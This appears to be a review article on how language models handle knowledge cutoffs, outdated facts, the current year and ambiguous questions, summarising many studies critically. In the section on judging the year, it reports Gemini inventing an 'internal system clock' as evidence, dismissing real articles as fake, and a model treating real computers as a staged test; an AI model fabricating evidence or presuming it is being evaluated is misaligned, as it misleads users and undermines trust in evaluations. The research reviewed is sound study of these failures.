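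Removing duplicates from training data can make this problem worse. Some developers deliberately repeat a recent copy of Wikipedia to bring a model up to date. Cheng and colleagues found that deduplication could remove these intended copies and leave the accidental ones.

The models in that work are now outdated, and the method needs access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the method to five more models. It also tested small OLMo 2 models, whose training data ends around 2023, on 18 facts that change regularly, and their answers did not consistently match a single year.

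Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used questions instead, which also work on closed models. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions about them. By hand, they picked 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, or about seven questions for each week. Each model had to answer briefly or say that it didn't know, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two people (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

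To find the cutoff, the researchers put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into stretches where the scores lie close to their average. Each extra division carries a penalty, so the algorithm adds one only where the average clearly shifts. The researchers didn't have to specify the number of shifts in advance.

Grok 4's scores stayed high until late 2024 and then collapsed, consistent with the November 2024 cutoff stated by its developer, xAI. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. They averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop was close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model was already less reliable on events from nearly two years earlier. Google's Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern, with drops in February 2023 and May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest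 that such models were first pre-trained on data up to early 2023 and later on a smaller amount of newer text.

That explanation calls for caution because at least eleven models from nine developers have a break in the results dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished collecting data in the same week. They may have relied on a shared source, or the questions may have become harder at that point. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because a model may have learned in post-training to decline questions about recent events that were in its data. Sonnet 4 refused 47% of questions in its middle period.

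The last break is more reliable, because it differs between models and usually falls close to the stated cutoff. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an exception, with scores that fell in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list. Asking the model for its cutoff didn't help, because it produced a third date, September 2021.

These models are a generation or more old, and the cutoffs developers have stated recently look more accurate. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates cutoffs from financial knowledge, and its estimates matched the stated knowledge cutoffs of Claude Haiku 4.5 (February 2025) and Gemini (March 2026). It found no explicit cutoff for the Qwen models it tested.

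A model's stated training cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date, so for a model whose weights don't change after release, only the release date is a safe upper limit. This complicates tests of whether a model can predict the future, because its training data may already cover the event.

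LLMLagBench uses questions about events for which there was no earlier answer. It therefore tests whether a model has learned from newer text, but not whether it will give a new fact instead of an old one. The models that had learned about Vietnam's reform but still answered from the old map would have passed such a test.

### Stale answers and confabulations inside the model

Both causes lead to an answer that the training data contained, which makes stale answers difficult to catch. Developers often look for errors by measuring entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. In Elbadry and colleagues' experiment, the average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 when the model named a holder who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for confabulations. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy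 missed 55% of those outdated answers. The model gave about 31% of the outdated answers with more confidence than the median correct answer.

Asking the model several times doesn't help much either. A model that is inventing a name may give a different one each time, but a model that has stored "Tuchel" tends to repeat it, so the answer looks reliable in a consistency test.

When a fact had changed since the cutoff and the model answered wrongly, confabulations were more common in this experiment than stale answers, making up 52% to 86% of the errors, depending on the model. By contrast, Phan and Nguyen's small models, which hadn't learned about the Vietnamese reform, mostly repeated the old facts. For wards where both the ward and the province had changed, 88% to 95% of their answers came from the old map. A model can repeat an old fact only if that fact was well known, and far more people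 write about a Vietnamese province than about the coach of a minor football club.

### Can a probe find outdated facts?

Elbadry and colleagues trained another linear probe to recognise questions whose answer had changed since the model's cutoff, which they call drift. They labelled a question "drifted" if the correct officeholder for the year in the question had taken office after the cutoff. For each question, they recorded the model's activations at one layer as it began its answer, giving a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, giving a score of *w·h + b*. Training adjusts the weights so that drifted questions score high and the rest score low. The researchers tested the probe on facts it hadn't seen in training.

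They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random drifted question gets a higher score than a random undrifted one. Suppose three drifted questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two undrifted ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a drifted and an undrifted question, only 0.4 against 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

The probes initially reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, but facts can only drift after the cutoff, so a probe could score well just by checking whether the question mentioned a late year. On questions about years after the cutoff, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

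That comparison makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. Wrong answers about unchanged facts made up 50% to 84% of each model's results. A measure of uncertainty should correctly flag many of these as likely errors, but in a test for drift those flags count as false alarms.

The result is puzzling because the weights stopped changing at the cutoff, so they can't contain news of what happened later. Whatever the probe reads must have been in the weights already or must come from the question. Some changes are predictable. By September 2022, newspapers had been reporting for months that Tom Wolf could not stand again as governor of Pennsylvania and that Josh Shapiro was a candidate to replace him. If a model's real cutoff is later than its stated one, it may also contain actual news of a few changes. But most coaching changes aren't scheduled in advance.

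The probe could instead be detecting how often facts of that kind change and how long after the last known holder's start the question is set. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much this would explain. Suppose half the questions are about coaches, who stay 18 months on average, and half are about owners, who stay ten years, with the questions spread evenly across the years 2023 to 2026. For a model with Llama-2's cutoff, a rule that used only the kind of fact and the year would have an AUROC of about 0.84. For a cutoff of June 2024 and questions about 2025 and 2026, it would be about 0.79. The actual probes scored 0.95 for Llama-2 and 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models with the later cutoff.

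The durations in this example are invented, and the probes beat the rule. But much of their success could come from information unrelated to any particular change, and a probe could improve on the rule by learning that some clubs sack their coaches more often than others. Elbadry and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the kind of fact or the year.

The researchers' main reply to this sort of objection is a cross-cutoff test. They took facts that had changed between the cutoffs of two models, gave both models the same questions, and compared the probe's scores. Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. Since the questions were identical, they argue, the probe must be measuring each model's knowledge.

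But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. One probe had learned to treat changes after September 2022 as drift, and another only changes from June 2024 onward. They could give different results for a question about 2023 because they had learned different dates, even if neither model contained any trace of the change. A stricter test would pair facts of the same kind, asked about the same year, whose holders had served equally long at the cutoff. In each pair, only one fact would have later changed.

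Other checks in the paper support a narrower claim about what the probe doesn't measure. It gave low scores to anachronisms, so it isn't simply detecting the name of a former holder. Removing the directions associated with correctness and uncertainty from the activations changed its AUROC by at most 0.001, so it isn't measuring confidence. Neither check rules out that the probe detects the year and the usual rate of change, since these aren't measures of confidence.

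Hossain and colleagues had much less success with a probe meant to detect when a model had stored both names but preferred the old one. Its AUROCs were only 0.47 to 0.66. The experiments used different models and questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, it is odd that a probe would do worse when the newer fact is in the weights than when it can't be. A possible explanation is that Elbadry and colleagues' probe mostly estimates how likely a fact is to have changed.

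Such an estimate could still be useful, because a chatbot could answer directly when the score is low and search the web when it is high, avoiding searches on questions about stable facts. Elbadry and colleagues write that this gives comparable accuracy at lower cost, but the May 2026 version of their paper contains no results for this approach. They tested small, old models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from 2022 to 2024, and leave open whether the finding holds for frontier models. A developer might also get much of the benefit without access to the model's activations by using a simple rule, such as always searching for the current coach of a football club.

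## How does a model judge what year it is?

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new Gemini 3 model that the year was 2025, and it answered that he was trying to trick it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account of what happened when he showed it articles and pictures. The model called everything fake, argued that genuine Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as evidence that the images were too. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and conceded that he must have been right. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock' after refusing to believe it* (2025) places the test a day before the model's release on 18 November.

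A language model has no clock. It can take the date from its context or look it up with a tool. Otherwise, it has to rely on its weights. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The articles he gave the model then created a knowledge conflict over the date itself.

Users had run into the same problem with the previous Gemini. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025, and it replied that its "internal system clock and calendar data" showed 3 April 2024. The model has no such clock, so it had made up this evidence. Its visible reasoning listed a typo by the user as the most likely explanation. Another user was troubleshooting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts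 on a network, and searched the software for a wrong date because the model repeatedly attributed the fault to one. Several people noticed that Gemini got the date right in Google's consumer app, where it had tools, but wrong on the developer site, where tools were off by default.

### When the model has the date

A model may reject the current date even when its system prompt states it. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit her AI newsletter and then reading the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but according to the summary, Gemini treated that date as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction. It also said it couldn't verify the scores of GPT-5, a real model. Gemini then returned ordinary edits that gave no sign of these doubts.

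Jeff Kaufman, who uses several models at work, was still seeing the pattern in February 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), he asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results, which were dated 2026, as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In Karpathy's case, search had settled the matter. When Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, the reasoning included the possibilities that the system clock was wrong and that he was really asking for predictions. Kaufman adds that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and tokens to get there.

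Pre-training is one possible explanation for why a model mistakes recent documents for fiction. If a corpus ends in January 2025, any page in it that treats November 2025 as the present is a forecast, a story or a mistake. A model trained on that corpus has good statistical grounds for reading a newsletter from November 2025 as fiction, and only later training on correctly dated conversations would teach it otherwise.

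A model can get a question about the year wrong even when it can state the date correctly. On 15 January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" when asked whether 2027 was next year, gave the day's date correctly, and then took back the "no", according to Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026). ChatGPT made and corrected the same mistake. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, said that 2027 was two years away and that next year was 2028. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly. "No" would have been the correct answer in 2024 or 2025. A model produces its reply one token at a time, so Claude answered "no" before it had written the date that contradicted it.

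Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that took the 2026 date on real computers as proof of a staged exercise. Anthropic later judged that the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

Single cases like these are good evidence that the failure exists, and Blair's shows that it can happen even when the system prompt gives the date. They don't show how common it is, because few people post a conversation in which the model got the year right. They are also poor evidence about causes. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini so heavily on tests that it came to treat everything as a test. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause is training against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Either kind of training could produce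 the transcripts that Blair and Kaufman saw, and both of them were reading summaries of the reasoning. To find out how a model arrives at a year, researchers need access to its weights and training data.

### Reading the year from a verb

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured which year small open models treat as the current one. They used two methods, and in the first they measured this without asking the model for the year.

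The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past forms and grouped "is" and "are" with "will", because English also uses the present tense for the future ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). On average, these five words had more than 90% of the probability. The researchers then repeated this with later years. The model's associative year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the others. If the past forms have 55% of the probability and the others 40% after "In 2022 there", but 42% and 52% after "In 2023 there", the associative year is 2023.

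The test covered 13 base models, which have only been pre-trained, with training cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023. The associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method of *Dated Data*, which finds the month whose Wikipedia articles a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's error to 0.75 years, and more than half of that came from OLMo 2 7B, whose estimate was off by five years.

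The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method. The two methods did about equally well on the five oldest models. The whole difference comes from the eight newer ones, for which the perplexity estimates fall three to five years before the cutoff. *Dated Data* traced such early dates to old copies of web pages in the training data. If that explanation is right, the estimates correctly identify the version of Wikipedia the model predicts best, and are wrong only as estimates of the date of the last document. Both methods can then be right about Llama 3.1 8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, even though its associative year is 2022 and it best predicts Wikipedia as of May 2019.

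The associative year seems to come from how often each tense follows a given year in the training data. OLMo 2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often phrases like "In 2021 there" come before "was" and how often before "is" or "will". In a sample from the first stage of pre-training, which uses a broad collection of web text, the counts crossed over at 2020, and the 1-billion-parameter model's associative year after that stage was 2021. In the second stage, which uses a smaller set of selected text, the counts crossed over at 2024, and the model's associative year moved to 2023. The model reproduces the proportions in its data, as we would expect from the 60/40 labels.

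Frequency would also explain the direction of the errors. Eight of the 13 models put the year too early and one put it too late. A corpus that ends in December 2023 contains one year of text written after 2022 but many years of text written before or during it, so "is" and "will" can still outnumber "was" in sentences about 2022.

The researchers looked for a single direction in OLMo 2 7B's activations that carries the information used to choose the verb's tense, and found one at the last token of the year. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb changed tense to match. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share in which both years take the same tense anyway. Copying the value from a sum such as "4 − 3 + 1741" also worked in the early layers, so the direction there seems to respond to any number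 that looks like a year. The model apparently looks up the tense that goes with a year much as it looks up the capital of a country.

### Asking for the year

The other measure, the declarative year, is the average of a model's answers when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models are bad at answering this. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had data running to 2023, but at the end of pre-training its average answer was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. It put only about 6% of its probability on the year it gave.

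After fine-tuning on sample conversations, the first step of post-training, all ten wordings of the question now produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%. Part of the change came simply from learning to answer questions. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples, the fine-tuned model still settled on a single year, but it was 2021 instead of 2023.

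The rest came from the years mentioned in those conversations. The researchers made eight more versions of the fine-tuning data, adding a fixed number to the years in each version or subtracting one. When they added 200, the resulting model gave the year as 2223. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was off by one. So when an assistant of this kind names the year without help, it is repeating the year in its fine-tuning conversations. A developer who reuses old conversations to train a new model could presumably make it give an outdated year.

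After fine-tuning, the two measures agree to within about a year, but the model does not seem to have a single idea of the present, because the network handles the two tests differently. In the associative test, switching off parts of the network had the largest effect at the year's tokens. In the declarative test, the most influential positions changed with the wording of the question, and the top one was often the first token of the prompt, whatever word it was.

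### Trying to move both years

If the two measures shared a mechanism, changing one should change the other. The researchers put "The current year is" and a year in the system prompt, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Their main model was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, fine-tuned with a similar line in every example. Its declarative year exactly matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and its associative year in 1.7%. For the same model fine-tuned without the line, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Fine-tuning with the line therefore had a large effect on the declarative year and almost no effect on the associative year.

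The 1.7% success rate amounts to six years out of 351. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so all six matches must be among those twelve target years. The model failed on the other 339, including 1912 and 2223, but a developer in 2026 doesn't need a model to write as if it were 1912. On the twelve years a developer is likely to care about, the success rate was about half.

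These matches may not be reliable enough to be encouraging. The researchers also measured how well the tenses fitted the target year across the whole range, using an average loss that counts the past tense as correct for every earlier year and the present or future as correct for every later one. Lower is better, and assigning 50% to each option throughout would score ln 2, or about 0.69. When told that it was 2029, the main model had an associative year of exactly 2029 but a loss of 0.91, which is worse than that baseline. The associative year is only the first crossing, so a bump in the curve can determine it.

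The same prompts on nine other models gave very uneven results. The table shows how often each measure matched the target exactly.

| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
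| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size doesn't predict much here. The largest Qwen model has the best associative score, but the one with 9 billion parameters does far worse than the one with 2 billion. Gemma 3 27B often failed even to repeat the year in its system prompt, which the 12-billion version nearly always did. 53.3% of 351 target years is 187, so in at least one model a line of text can shift the tenses far from where pre-training left them. The paper's claim that prompting can't reliably move the associative year holds up, though prompting can sometimes move it.

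Fine-tuning on shifted years worked somewhat better than prompting the 1-billion-parameter model, at least when the shift was forward. When the data was shifted back to 1988, 2005, 2008 or 2017, the associative year stayed at 2020. When it was shifted forward to 2029, 2041 and 2058, the associative year was 2029, 2040 and 2050, respectively, but with a target of 2223 it was only 2022. Developers need to shift the year forward, but the fit to the target was again poor for the three forward shifts that seemed to work, with losses between 0.81 and 1.52.

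The researchers also tried weight editing, which changes a small set of weights directly to install a new association. An edit aimed at the sentence "The current year is" set the declarative year to the target in all eight cases but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the link between years and tenses brought the associative year within six years of the target in all eight cases and matched it exactly in five, with losses of 0.10 or less. After this edit, the declarative year was still 2022 or 2023. The paper reports no attempt to combine the two edits or to add a dated system prompt to a model with edited tenses, which would be the obvious next steps.

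### What a date in the system prompt can do

Putting the current date in the prompt is still the easiest remedy, and it works best on models that saw such date lines in post-training. Meta's Llama 3 models have the current date in their standard system prompt. If a developer leaves it out, the model has to infer the year from what it learned in training, as users of Google's developer site found.

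The line can also improve answers about facts, as it did when Hossain and colleagues asked about officeholders and when Phan and Nguyen asked about Vietnamese provinces. In those cases the weights already held the new fact. For events after the training cutoff, a date can at best alert a model that its knowledge may be old and that it should search.

An associative year that lags behind may not matter much for factual questions. Before post-training, the OLMo 2 models had associative years of 2023 and 2024. But when van Adrichem and colleagues asked them for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics or the newest British prime minister, they gave the answer that was current in 2023 only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Having the right associative year didn't help them find the right name, and the experiments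 on officeholders and provinces suggest that a date in the prompt can help even when the associative year is wrong.

It could matter more for prose. Someone who asks for a draft about the 2026 World Cup in October 2026 doesn't want to read that there "will be" 48 teams. The associative test measures this choice of verb, but it uses a three-word fragment, and a real request contains many other clues to the tense. Nobody has shown that the associative year caused the Gemini episodes, though a model whose tenses place 2025 in the future might well treat news from 2025 as invented. The researchers could have tested this by asking their models about recent events before and after editing the models' tenses, but they report only how the edits changed the two measures of the year.

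The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating the tense test on those systems would require access to their probabilities. The Gemini versions in the anecdotes are also no longer Google's newest. A fairer test of current models would use the two or three years after each one's cutoff, when people will be using it.

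## What does a chatbot do with a question that has several meanings?

Questions can be ambiguous for reasons other than a missing date. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sorted ambiguous questions into six types, plus a category for the rest. The examples in the table are theirs.

| What is unclear | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any year |
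| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The productions of 1982, 1999 and 2014 |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Europe, the Western Front or a single battle |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A translation of the phrase, or the flower it stands for |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The American or the British broadcast |

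One question can belong to several types. "Who won the league?" leaves out the year, the country and the sport.

Su and Cardie took their questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset that much of the research on this subject still uses. It contains 14,042 questions that people typed into Google before January 2018. Annotators found several plausible answers to over half of them and rewrote each ambiguous question as a set of clear ones. People using a search box expect a page of results to choose from, so they may leave out more detail than they would when writing to a chatbot.

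The "over half" figure is also rough. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random and found 575 ambiguous, whereas *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) drew 1,000 from the training portion and counted 121 with more than one answer. The two counts may rest on different readings of the annotations. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) describe the annotations as often incomplete or noisy, and compile a more reliable set of 100 questions by hand.

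### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie gave their 1,000 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. In one test the models had to answer the questions, and in another they had to judge whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then classified each response from the first test as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

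When asked whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when they only had to answer, seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the same questions, and seven asked for clarification less than 1% of the time. Claude Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, but ambiguity doesn't seem to have been the reason, because it also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions.

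The paper's title describes the models as "knowing", which overstates what some of them can do. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also said this of 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 70% and 68%, so its answer had almost nothing to do with whether the question was ambiguous. Claude Sonnet recognised only 55% of the ambiguous questions but called just 30% of the clear ones ambiguous, the widest gap of the ten models. The models may have been right about some of the "clear" questions, if the annotators had missed a reading. Sonnet could evidently tell the two kinds apart to some degree, but it still asked about only 2.3% of the ambiguous ones.

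GPT-5 nano's labels aren't entirely consistent either. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, yet it labeled only 93.4% as containing an answer and nothing else. Under its instructions, the two figures should match. The mismatch doesn't undermine the main result, but differences of one or two percentage points between models mean little.

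When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%. The models asked clarifying questions even less often, with Haiku's rate falling to 2.4% and Sonnet's to 0.3%. GPT-4o also became more likely to call questions clear, recognising 62% of the ambiguous ones instead of 80%, though three other models moved noticeably in the opposite direction. Su and Cardie suspect that many models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has more than one.

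All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. (The text calls the Claude models 3.5, while one table lists 4.5 versions.)

### Do newer models ask more?

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,649 cases built from 1,142 ambiguous questions in the AmbigQA dataset. In each case, a simulated user had one reading of the question in mind. The user corrected wrong guesses and answered relevant questions, drawing only on a fixed list of details for that reading. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgment.

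Without special instructions, both models mostly answered straight away. GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, and Opus 4.6 made 0.88. They tended to choose the most prominent reading, such as the United States over Britain or a film over a radio play, and sometimes ignored a restriction in the question, like "as of 2017".

Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 to ask a question whenever it detected ambiguity. Wrong assumptions fell to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The model asked 1.83 questions per conversation that it had already asked or that the user had already settled. It also kept splitting one distinction into finer ones and asked people to confirm interpretations that were already correct. The share of conversations without a wrong assumption or a wasted question fell from 32% to 25%.

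Asking worked better when the choices were limited. In a test where users wanted charts drawn from a table, the same instruction reduced wrong assumptions from 1.16 to 0.73 with hardly any repetition, and trouble-free conversations rose from 20% to 30%. A more detailed prompt, based on the mistakes in 600 conversations, raised the share of trouble-free conversations on AmbigQA to 39%. Those 600 conversations came from the same three benchmarks that the researchers used to test the prompt, so the prompt might help less elsewhere.

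*FinInteract* (2026) tests more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, on ambiguous questions about finance. In one condition, seven models could only search for the answer, and in the other they could also question a simulated user. Being able to ask clearly helped only Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weakest searcher, while the other six scored about the same or worse. Each condition had 50 questions, so the standard error of a score could be as large as 7 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

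GPT-4o, an older model in the same study, asked a clarifying question in 99% of cases, and its first question concerned the right kind of ambiguity 94% of the time. But it then failed to use what it was told, and 87% of its errors were responses that didn't commit to an answer.

The evidence for GPT-6 is so far only anecdotal. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports that the chatbot still tends to choose its own interpretation and answer with full confidence, but the article describes no test of this.

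How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the setting. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let a model use up to five turns of a conversation to ask questions. GPT-4.1, which had asked for clarification on 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, used an average of 1.2 turns. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible from the wording, which probably accounts for part of the difference. A low rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't mean that a model can't ask.

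### Does training reward answers over questions?

Su and Cardie blame the incentives in training. If annotators rate answers above clarifying questions, post-training teaches the model to answer.

Chatbots guess at the meaning of a question instead of asking partly because of how they are scored. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 points on average, while even a sensible clarifying question earns zero. A developer who uses such a test to choose between a version of a model that guesses and one that asks will pick the one that guesses.

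Whether this explains the behaviour of commercial chatbots is conjecture, because Su and Cardie trained no models and had no access to the rewards that OpenAI or Anthropic used. The best support comes from experiments on small models, where researchers can change the reward and measure the effect. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions. When they removed the bonus, the model asked about far fewer of them. *It Depends* (2025) found that training a model on a set of preferred replies that included clarifying questions made it ask and hedge much more often, and recommends adding more clear cases that call for direct answers.

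These experiments show that rewards can make a model ask for clarification more often, but not that ordinary post-training made it ask less. The model may have rarely asked even before post-training, because its pre-training text comes from people, who often don't ask either. Testing the same model before and after post-training would help separate the two explanations.

### The case for guessing

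Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The instructions contained phrases such as "the previous one" that could refer to more than one thing. The researchers found only one case where a later clarifying question was even loosely about an ambiguous reference. Builders usually guessed, placed a block, and corrected it if the other person objected. Language models given the same conversations asked about such references more often than people did, and reasoning seemed to make them ask more.

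Guessing makes sense here because moving a block takes a moment. To put this in general terms, let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading is the right one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking, in the user's time and patience. Answering at once loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If the user's reply always settles the matter, asking loses *c*. So asking pays when

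*(1 − p) × L > c*.

With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 1, a guess loses 3 on average if *L* is 10, so the system should ask. If *L* is 2, a guess loses 0.6 on average, so the system should answer. The two options are equally good when *L* is about 3.3.

*L* depends on whether the user notices the mistake. Someone who meant the Annie of 1982 and reads "In the 2014 film, Annie was played by ..." can see what happened and put it right in one message. The loss is then about the same as the cost of a question, and at *L* = *c* guessing is the better choice whatever the value of *p*. If the reply gives just a name, the user may go away with the wrong actress. A chatbot can therefore make guessing safer by saying which reading it has chosen. (An agent that deletes files on the strength of a guess may face a far larger *L*.)

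The rule also assumes that asking leads to a right answer, which was often not true in *FinInteract*. If the answer after a clarifying question is right with probability *q*, asking loses *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, and it pays only when

*(q − p) × L > c*.

In the example with *L* = 10, suppose the model is right 80% of the time after asking. Then the benefit of asking is (0.8 − 0.7) × 10 = 1, which only just offsets the penalty for asking. A model that asks good questions but uses the replies poorly should mostly guess.

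In Ta and colleagues' benchmark, a conversation earns one point if the model identifies what the user meant, and loses points for every token the model produces and for useless questions. K2-Think V2 identified the right meaning 74% of the time, but it averaged four questioning turns and used so many tokens that its score was −4.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.66, with a success rate of 84% and an average of 1.4 questioning turns. Even so, its improvement over answering immediately was less than half that of the benchmark's own reference strategy. When the task was to recommend a product, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than an immediate recommendation would have. All of these scores depend on the token penalty Ta and colleagues chose, and a doctor or a lawyer might set it much lower.

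### Answering every reading

A chatbot can also answer every reading of the question, as many early systems did. Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, worked on a benchmark called ASQA, which requires a system to combine the different short answers into one long one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking a single clarifying question instead, and supplied one for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

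Listing the answers for all three Annies takes one sentence and saves the user a turn. But Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had an average of 4.3 readings each, and every extra reading is another chance to be wrong. When the researchers asked the models the clear versions of each question one at a time, the best model got every version right for only 22% of the ambiguous questions, or 25% with Wikipedia passages. A complete list from one of these models would usually have contained a mistake. Current models may well do better, but Dutta and colleagues did not include such lists in their comparison.

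### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The number of readings a model can offer depends on its stored knowledge. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The researchers call the number of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, which here is two. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give, which is one for a model that has learned only about the 2016 film.

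CircleClar, a method for estimating model ambiguity, needs no access to a model's weights. It asks the model several times to list every plausible answer, then combines the lists. For each answer, the model writes a clearer question that should lead to it. For Sterling Holloway, that question might specify the 1967 film. The model then answers each clearer question several times, and an answer stays on the list only if the model gives it often enough. The system declines to answer if the final list is empty, answers if one answer remains, and asks which reading the user means if two or more remain.

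Tang and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. On 1,000 AmbigQA questions, they compared each model's final list of answers with those it could reliably give when asked a clear version of the question. They used F1, a score that is high only if a list includes most of the correct answers and few wrong ones. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, CircleClar scored 46, compared with 25 for asking once for a list. For GPT-5.5 the scores were 49 and 47, so the extra checking made little difference. CircleClar was also the best method overall for deciding whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. Putting the same rule in the prompt for the model to apply brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction.

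The check can't catch an error that a model makes every time, because the model will give the same wrong name again. I would also question the rule for lists with one answer if it were a product's only safeguard.

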